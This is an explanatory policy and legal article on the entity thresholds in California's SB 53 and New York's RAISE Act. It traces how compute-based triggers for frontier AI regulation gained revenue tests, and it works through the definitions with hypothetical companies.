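# Entity thresholds in US state frontier AI laws: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

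## From model thresholds to company thresholds, 2024 to mid-2025

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and rewritten in March 2026, regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Both place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. This combination of a model threshold and a company threshold came out of a dispute, which began before either law, over which kind a statute on advanced AI should use.

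A law's trigger is the condition that decides whether its duties apply to someone. Most triggers contain a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives whoever exceeds it more scrutiny. Thresholds are common in American law. For example, businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve. Thresholds are always somewhat crude, because most risks rise gradually but the added scrutiny begins at a single point.

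AI thresholds have usually been based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training consists of running the model over enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists the advantages of using this measure. More compute generally yields a more capable model, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Training at the frontier also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act has one at 10^25.

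A compute threshold alone is model-based regulation, because a feature of a particular model triggers the duties. Use-based regulation depends on what someone does with AI. For example, Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans for any AI system that materially affects a person's access to things such as jobs, loans and insurance. In entity-based regulation, a feature of the company, such as its spending, triggers duties that cover the company's activities as a whole. A hybrid trigger combines a feature of a model with a feature of the company.

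### SB 1047 and its cost line

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the most prominent American attempt at model-based regulation. It would have required developers of "covered models" to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains the second criterion as future-proofing: as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to get the same performance, so a threshold based on compute alone misses a growing number of capable models.

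Critics, by contrast, worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the performance clause would eventually cover smaller ones too, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Wiener gave way on both points. He announced at a town hall that a covered model would also have to cost at least $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, as Transformer's *Wiener* reports. The June amendment added the cost threshold and dropped the performance clause.

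The bill joined the compute and cost thresholds with "and", so the cost threshold could only reduce the number of models covered. Developers were to calculate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. If an operation costs *p* dollars, a model has to exceed 10^26 or 10^8/*p* operations, whichever is larger. These are equal when *p* is 10^-18, or one dollar per billion billion operations. Compute cost more than that in 2024, so the cost threshold did not yet exclude any models. But each halving of the price below that point would have doubled the number of operations required, so at fifty cents a model would have needed 2 × 10^26. The Institute for Law & AI describes the result as a reversal. The May text guarded against covering too few models as algorithms improved, while the final text guarded against covering too many as compute got cheaper.

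A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027 onward. Only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the reasons for making the compute threshold adjustable. The most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, and better data and designs might one day make a model of that size dangerous. Alternatively, models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and testing them rigorously would make no sense once models a hundred or a thousand times larger existed.

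Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups routinely exceeded it. Its evidence doesn't support this, because it cited startups that had raised well over $100 million, whereas the bill counted the computing cost of training one model. The firm had a better case on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. At that stage, the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, also has a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning.

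This trigger did not depend on the company's size. The bill would have covered a small firm with a rich backer on its first big training run, but not a large company that trained only small models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, but applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. The first objection calls for a better way to identify dangerous models, and the second for regulating how models are used. Newsom proposed no measure of "actual risks" that a developer could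 apply before training, when several of SB 1047's duties began. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* counters that compute thresholds were only ever a first step in picking out models that deserve a closer look, and that a regime without them would fall hardest on startups.

### The California Report on thresholds

The month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published its final report on June 17, 2025. The report's chapter on scoping sorts thresholds for AI developers into four kinds and gives a precedent from another field for each.

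| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Partial exemption from injury logs for employers with at most 10 employees |
| Cost-level | Compute-related cost of developing a model | Clean Air Act permits for plants above a set tonnage of pollutant a year |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit on lead in children's products |
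| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | EU rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

Bommasani and colleagues count training compute as a cost-level measure, though most participants in the American debate treat it as a property of the model. By default, they advise picking the kind of threshold that fits the law's purpose, then checking practical matters such as when the number becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can verify it. A developer can estimate compute before training, but test results and user numbers can't trigger duties that apply during training, because the developer learns the results only after development and the number of users only after release.

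They argue against thresholds based on company size: "Generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape." Small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as head count. A size threshold can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because it does not separate AI work from the rest of the business.

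The authors warn only against "generic" measures of company size, meaning customary ones that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. This leaves room for measures of a company's AI work. Although they reject company size as a way to identify risky developers, in the same chapter they suggest head count or revenue as a suitable threshold when the aim is to shield startups.

They write that compute should not be the only threshold and may work best as a low-cost initial filter for deciding who deserves more scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reaches the same conclusion but acknowledges that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between any fixed compute threshold and the level of risk.

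### The case against compute triggers

Three weeks later, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for moving the trigger to the company altogether. They accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but object to the threshold of 10^26 operations. No research finding marks that figure as the point where catastrophic risk begins. SB 1047's supporters meant it to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, because they expected the next advance to come from much larger training runs. That assumption was appealing, according to Caputo (2025), because while capability followed scale, regulators could see who was scaling up by watching chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a new model would be able to do.

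In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. o1 did significantly better than other frontier models, above all in mathematics and coding, and it improved further when given more computing time per question. A training-compute threshold does not count this additional computing, called inference compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition, while people disagree about o1 itself. Their evidence of o1-mini's size is thin. It comes from a Microsoft paper that put the model at 100 billion parameters, and they admit the paper could be mistaken. The pattern did repeat within months, however, when another small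 model, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding.

Using more compute at inference is only one way to keep a model below a training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites three others from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to define. When the first compute thresholds appeared, the standard view was that about 99 percent of the compute budget went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and rising. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute other models use to produce synthetic training data, and whether repeated operations count twice when a run crashes and restarts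 from a checkpoint. They also raise the case of a model that keeps learning after release, so that running it is also training it. In another case, a covered model produces a more efficient design, which the developer uses to build a strong successor with fewer than 10^26 operations.

They concede that a legislature could answer all of this, but they worry that two states would answer differently, so that one model is covered in one state but not the other, and that companies would arrange their compute accounts to stay just below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) confirms that no standardized method of counting existed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the American and European rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Toner and Fist had foreseen the gaming of thresholds in 2023, comparing it to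 splitting up bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Still, the counting method matters mainly for models close to the threshold, because a developer that exceeds 10^26 several times over is covered on any reasonable count.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As frontier training runs grow, ordinary models eventually pass the old figure, and the regulator's attention spreads to companies that are no longer at the frontier. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but it would still miss the small reasoning models below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose a trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities. People disagree about how to measure them, and a developer that comes under the law only once it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look.

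### Risks that belong to no single model

The argument so far would support a better model-based trigger, but no one has one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from a model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models. It might vet its staff poorly and let in someone who sabotages a safety-critical system, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. Rules about how a developer handles particular models do not cover any of these cases.

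Other risks come from combining models with each other or with their surroundings. Dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little compute to train. If a company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the other systems, strategies and people around it. A company might also have both a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model with that knowledge.

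Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with drugs and banking. American law regulates drugs product by product. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does afterwards. Much of banking law applies to the institution, because a bank offers its services continuously and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider frontier AI closer to banking, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring against new attacks and one compromised model can corrupt others that its developer builds or supervises with it. The comparison with banking is less apt for a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, since it no longer controls the copies, much as a drug manufacturer no longer controls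 pills that have left the factory.

Their sample trigger covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This roughly means training broadly capable models on large and diverse datasets with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human cognition. They offer the wording as an illustration and would consider other amounts, or a trigger based only on compute spending. They argue that a spending trigger would need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do.

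The $1 billion research spending test avoids one of the California Report's complaints, since a retailer that experiments with AI does not spend that much on building general-purpose models. But someone still has to decide which salaries, failed experiments and shared data centers count as covered research, and what aim was "foreseeable". Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, objects to compute thresholds because compute is a cost, which firms try to cut, whereas firms do not generally try to become smaller. Research spending is also a cost, so by that reasoning a measure of size such as revenue would be a sturdier trigger, although it is a weaker sign that a company is building frontier AI.

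Ball and Ramakrishnan also distinguish a law's trigger from its substance. A statute could cover a company because of a model it trained, then regulate all of the company's risky activities. The trigger could also be a hybrid. Their example is a company that has trained a model with over 10^26 operations and also spends, or plans to spend, a certain amount each year on compute or research. They expect such a law to have many of the benefits of entity-based regulation and some of the defects of a compute threshold, and they call it a possible "intermediate step" toward a trigger based more fully on the company. SB 53 took this form within months, with revenue in place of spending.

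### Evasion, and danger behind the frontier

A company could try to evade a spending trigger by dividing its research among several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that existing law already addresses such tactics. Courts can disregard sham corporate structures, bankruptcy law allows related companies to be consolidated, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a bad-faith split would be easy to notice. Their response is convincing if the statute includes a rule for related companies, but the sample trigger refers to "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates. SB 1047 at least defined "person" to include a group acting in concert.

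The other objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call perhaps more concerning, is that dangerous capabilities may spread. If models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covers only the largest spenders misses many developers of dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the frontier would still carry risks of its own, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents, and would still need its own rules. For the risks from other models, they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure resilient, and admit that they have no very good answer. Newsom had the same worry about smaller models, and the California Report made the same point about DeepSeek. An entity-based trigger would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI built it, but would not cover an equally capable model from a company that spends $50 million a year.

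## California's SB 53: how a compute test gained a revenue test, 2025

When Senator Wiener's SB 53 passed the California Senate 37–0 in May 2025, it dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On July 8, three weeks after the California Report came out, Wiener amended it to make the largest developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. In a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he promised that the bill would cover only the most advanced models of a few companies with ample resources.

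The July 8 text defined a "large developer" by compute alone. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the term meant a person who had trained, or initiated the training of, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition did not measure the company's size, but the draft included a legislative finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers", who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on developing models.

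From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General could have replaced this definition by regulation, and could have used other measures, such as a model's capabilities or a developer's financial resources. If the Attorney General concluded that less well-funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only send the Legislature a proposal, and covering those developers would have required a new statute.

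### $100 million, then $500 million

By the July 16 hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener had agreed to add a revenue test, under which a large developer must also have had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. In support of the test, the committee cited the California Report's warning that compute works best as an initial filter, and said it wanted to avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups".

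The California Report supports the second reason better than the first. It accepts revenue as a way to shield startups, but not as a way to identify risky developers, and a company's revenue does not show whether its model is dangerous. Companies had to meet both tests, so adding the revenue test could only shrink the group covered. The revenue test did not bring in retailers that only dabble in AI, but it let more small developers of risky models fall outside the law.

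The committee cited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the $100 million figure. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on July 7, proposed transparency rules for the largest developers and gave two examples of cutoffs that the company had discussed internally. One was annual revenue on the order of $100 million. The other was research and development or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year, the same amount that Ball and Ramakrishnan used in their sample trigger. Anthropic joined the examples with "or" and invited startups to comment on them. The committee adopted only the revenue figure, so a lab that spent billions of investors' money before selling anything would not have been covered. Anthropic (2026) kept a spending alternative in its June 2026 proposal, which recommended covering developers of models above 10^25 operations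 that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Wiener's amendments of September 5 raised the revenue figure to $500 million and changed much else about who and what the bill covered.

| | July 8 | July 16 | September 5 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test | None | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
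| Whose revenue counts | – | The developer's | The developer's and its affiliates' |
| Developers below the revenue figure | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Models under the duties | Foundation models, with exclusions the developer must explain | Same | Frontier models only |
| Who can change the definition | Attorney General, from 2027 | Same | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

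The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes all these changes to "opposition concerns" and does not name anyone who asked for $500 million. Opponents' letters explain some of the changes. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to the law, and suggested that yearly review by a legislative committee might keep the definition up to date more reliably. They also asked the Legislature not to capture "all big foundational models". The September text met both objections.

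On revenue, however, the same groups argued the opposite way, saying the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They pointed to DeepSeek and repeated the argument in September, after the revenue threshold had gone up. Another opponent, the Chamber of Progress, attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. So the published letters do not show who wanted the higher revenue threshold.

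Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8. It approved of the exemptions for startups and smaller companies and called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", but cautioned that some powerful models might fall below it. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power the amendments had removed three days earlier. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7. The Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

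The enacted law omits the earlier finding that the threshold of 10^26 operations captures only rich developers. In finding (k), the legislature states its aim of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." In finding (n), it acknowledges that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

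Finding (k) describes the revenue test poorly. The compute test already exempts companies behind the frontier. The revenue test helps a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and still earns little. In 2025, such a company needed a very large sum from investors to pay for the training, so it could afford to write a safety framework. The revenue test makes more sense as preparation for cheaper computing. If the price of 10^26 operations keeps falling, small firms will cross the compute threshold, and the revenue test will exempt them from the heavier duties without a new statute.

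### The enacted definition, clause by clause

The final definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces them. New York's rewritten law uses the same compute and revenue tests, so most of the questions below arise there too.

SB 53 defines a **foundation model** as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model has to meet all three conditions, so a system that only predicts protein structures would presumably not qualify, however much compute its developer used. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

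SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, before it has used 10^26 operations and even if it never releases the model. Intent is hard for an outsider to check. A developer that plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations is not covered until it decides to extend the run past the threshold. The definition also has no end date, so a company that trained one frontier model and then stopped training models still fits the words "has trained".

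The compute count starts with the first training run and adds the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model. This settles one of the counting problems Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, the growing share of compute used in later stages. The definition has no rule for synthetic training data or for runs that crash and restart.

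SB 53 is also unclear about how to treat a firm that fine-tunes another firm's model. Suppose firm A publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated firm B adds 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If B must count A's original run, B is a frontier developer. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person" has used, and B has used only 2 × 10^25. On that reading, the modified model is a frontier model, but neither firm has used enough computing power on it to be a frontier developer.

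The second reading fits the wording better and avoids an odd result. If the original run always counted, a hobbyist who used a home computer to adjust a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer. Still, B could not be certain, because the definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes "the original training run". SB 1047 had dealt with this case through separate compute and cost thresholds for fine-tuning, but SB 53 has no equivalent. The trade groups asked in both July and September for clearer lines between original and downstream developers. The enacted counting rule adds the words "the developer applies" to the July text, which helps a little.

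An **affiliate** is a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Parent and sister companies both qualify. If one founder controls both a small AI lab and a large retail chain, the chain's sales count toward the lab's $500 million revenue threshold.

The law does not define "control". A shareholder with most of the votes has control in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is less clear whether an investor does with, say, 30 percent of the shares, a board seat, and a contract to supply all of the lab's computing. If so, and the investor is a big technology company, a lab with almost no sales is a large frontier developer. Otherwise, the lab has only the lighter duties. The legislative analyses don't resolve this question, and parts of them were out of date when legislators voted. For example, the Office of Senate Floor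 Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprints a statement by Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, although amendments had already deleted that power.

The affiliate rule applies to revenue, not compute. If a parent company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a subsidiary then trains it with another 4 × 10^25, together they pass the threshold, but neither does alone. A court might treat the two as one person or count the parent's run toward the subsidiary's total, but the definitions don't require it to do either.

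The revenue test uses "annual gross revenues … in the preceding calendar year." These include all sales before costs, from any line of business and any country, but ordinarily not money from investors. Because the year is already complete, a company's status stays fixed from January to December, and a company whose sales shrink can drop out of the upper tier the following January. Unlike SB 1047's dollar threshold, the $500 million does not rise with inflation.

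### Duties of each tier

Most of the obligations fall only on large frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out. Some concern how a developer runs itself, and others apply to a particular model, usually when it is released.

| | Duties attached to the company | Duties attached to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | No retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Basic transparency report at each release; report of any critical safety incident, normally within 15 days |
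| Large frontier developers only | Published frontier AI framework, reviewed yearly; internal governance practices to carry it out; regular summaries of risks from internal use; anonymous reporting channel for staff | Summaries, in the transparency report, of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |

The main company-level duty is to publish a frontier AI framework. In it, a large frontier developer describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it makes sure its staff follow the framework. The company must comply with what it publishes. The internal-use summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and cover risks from models the company is using itself, including unreleased ones.

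A smaller frontier developer has much less to do. Its transparency report gives a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any use restrictions. None of this concerns catastrophic risk. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes the civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, as applying to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish its report would apparently not face that fine.

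The September amendments also reduced the range of models that the duties cover. Under the July draft, a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 had duties for its other foundation models too. It had to identify in its safety protocol any models it excluded because they posed no material catastrophic risk, publish a transparency report for each new foundation model, and report incidents involving any of its foundation models. Wiener's statement that the bill applied "only to the most advanced models" was therefore inaccurate in July, but the amendments made it accurate. The framework, the transparency report and the mandatory incident reports now concern only models above 10^26. According to AGORA's copy, the law only encourages developers to report incidents with other foundation models.

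A company might have a flagship model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a small reasoning model trained separately with 2 × 10^25. Under the July draft, it would have had to assess both or publish its reason for leaving the small one out. Under the enacted law, it can ignore the small one, even if that model gives better advice on growing viruses than the flagship does. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrated this problem with o1-mini, and the July draft had largely solved it for any developer with at least one model above the threshold. The changes between July and September therefore made the trigger depend more on the company but applied the duties to fewer of its models.

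### Four invented companies

The table applies three versions of the definition to four hypothetical cases. "Full duties" means the duties each version required of its top tier.

| Company | July 8 | July 16 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in revenue, largest model 5 × 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Startup with $40 million in revenue, model of 3 × 10^26 | Full duties | None | Lighter duties |
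| Subsidiary with no revenue, model of 2 × 10^26, parent with $80 billion in revenue | Full duties | None | Full duties |
| Lab with a model of 2 × 10^26 and $300 million in revenue last year, which passes $500 million this October | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties until January 1, then full duties |

The rich company falls outside every version, because revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute test. It could train ten separate models of 5 × 10^25 operations each, 5 × 10^26 in all, and still have no duties, because the law counts each model's compute separately. If it used another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve one of them, it would enter the top tier at once.

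As the startup's case shows, the September amendments widened the bill in one respect as well as narrowing it. The July 16 amendments had excluded developers below the revenue threshold. The new lower tier covered them again but gave them few duties. The startup would move to the upper tier if a company with $460 million or more in sales gained control of it and their combined sales for the preceding year exceeded $500 million.

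The July 16 text counted only the revenue of "the person", so a large company could have stayed below the threshold by putting its AI research in a separate firm that sold nothing. The enacted law also counts the revenue of "affiliates", which adds the parent's $80 billion to the subsidiary's zero. The duties fall on the subsidiary, which trained the model, and the parent does not become a frontier developer merely by owning it.

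The lab that passes $500 million in October has about three months' notice, because until January the preceding calendar year is still the one in which it earned $300 million. The delay is longer if "passing $500 million" refers to annualized revenue, which fast-growing companies often report and which is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose the lab's monthly revenue rises steadily from $20 million in January to $41.7 million in October, an annualized $500 million. By the end of December it has taken in about $400 million for the year. It then keeps the lighter duties throughout the next year, even if it earns several billion dollars in that time, and becomes a large frontier developer the following January, about fourteen months after that October.

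## New York's RAISE Act: from compute spending to revenue, 2025 and 2026

When Wiener added a revenue test to SB 53, New York's legislature had already passed a bill that measured AI developers by what they spent on training. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it as the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both houses passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. The rewritten law replaced the spending test, which had been on the statute book for a little over three months, with California's revenue test.

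### The definitions signed in December 2025

The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bases its threshold on "compute cost". This is the cost of the compute used in a model's final training run, at average US cloud prices when training starts, as the developer reasonably assesses it. An earlier print of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, counted all the compute used to train the model. Adding the word "final" excluded experiments and failed runs, which can be expensive. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost, including data and software work as well as compute, comes before the final run.

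Under the December text, a model was a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the compute cost exceeded $100 million. SB 1047 had used the same test, with the same side effect that a model would need more operations to qualify as compute got cheaper. A model also counted if a developer had distilled it from a model that met this test, at a compute cost above $5 million.

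In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", typically by having the teacher answer many questions and training the student to give the same answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so a threshold based only on compute would not cover it. The bill defined distillation fairly narrowly. It included only supervised learning, in which the student imitates given examples, so it probably excluded students trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher grading their attempts. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have similar capabilities. Because the teacher had to be a model above 10^26 operations, the definition excluded a model distilled from another distilled model.

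All the duties fell on "large developers", defined as persons that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models. For most companies the spending requirement made no difference, since anyone who had trained a frontier model from scratch had already spent more than $100 million on that model alone. It mattered only to firms whose frontier models were all distilled. A firm that spent $6 million on each would have needed seventeen to exceed $100 million.

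The bill did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient became the large developer, even if it had never trained a model itself. Publishing a model's weights would not normally end a company's duties under this rule, because the company would keep some rights.

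### The chapter amendment

New York governors can use a chapter amendment to change a bill that the legislature has already passed. According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Hochul does this by agreeing to sign a bill only if lawmakers immediately revise it as she asks. Issie Lapowsky (2025) reports in Transformer that Hochul first proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with SB 53, almost word for word. Legislators won some concessions on duties, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they did not get the spending test back.

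Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection applies more to the bill's duties than to its scope. The December text required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but defined neither phrase. Who had to comply, however, depended on three specific figures: 10^26 operations, $100 million and $5 million. The memo's list of agreed changes, quoted in the firm's earlier *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, consists of standardized safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, and does not mention revenue.

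Legislators introduced the chapter amendment in January 2026, as S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeals the December article and enacts a new one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The December bill was to take effect on March 19, ninety days after signature, so the spending test seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

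The new section 1420 (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026) keeps the compute test and replaces the spending test with a revenue test. The compute and revenue tests have the same wording as California's, so revenue matters only once a company has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Many summaries leave out the compute test. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) defines a large frontier developer by revenue alone. Taken literally, these summaries would include big supermarket chains. Andrews's summary also excludes a frontier developer with $40 million in revenue, which has lighter duties under the law.

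The rewrite changed more than the measure of a company's size.

| | Signed December 2025 | Effective January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Foundation model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Company test for full duties | More than $100 million in total compute cost on frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates |
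| Coverage begins | Once the developer has trained a frontier model | When training starts |
| Frontier developers that fail the company test | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Academic research | Accredited universities are not large developers | Accredited universities in New York State, and the Empire AI consortium, are exempt from the whole law |
| Sale of a frontier model | Buyer takes over the duties | No rule |

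Some of these changes widen the law. Coverage now starts earlier, and a low training cost no longer excludes a model from the definition. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $75 million. It would have had no duties under the December text because the model cost too little, but it is a large frontier developer under the new text.

The lack of a rule on sales narrows the definition of a frontier developer. A company that buys a frontier model outright, but not the firm that made it, does not become a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. The seller remains one because it "has trained" the model, even if it no longer controls it.

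The university exemption matters more now that the threshold is based on revenue, since a big research university can take in over $500 million a year without spending much on AI. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California has no such broad explicit exemption, so the two laws could treat the same university project differently.

### A lab without revenue and a firm that distills

Suppose a lab with no revenue and no affiliates spends $400 million on the final training run of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the December text, it would have been a large developer, subject to every duty in the bill and to penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under the new text, it is only a frontier developer, with much the same lighter duties as in California. The civil penalties in the new section 1427, up to $1 million for a first violation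 and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. However much the lab spends on training, it stays in the lower tier until its own revenue or an affiliate's puts it above the revenue threshold.

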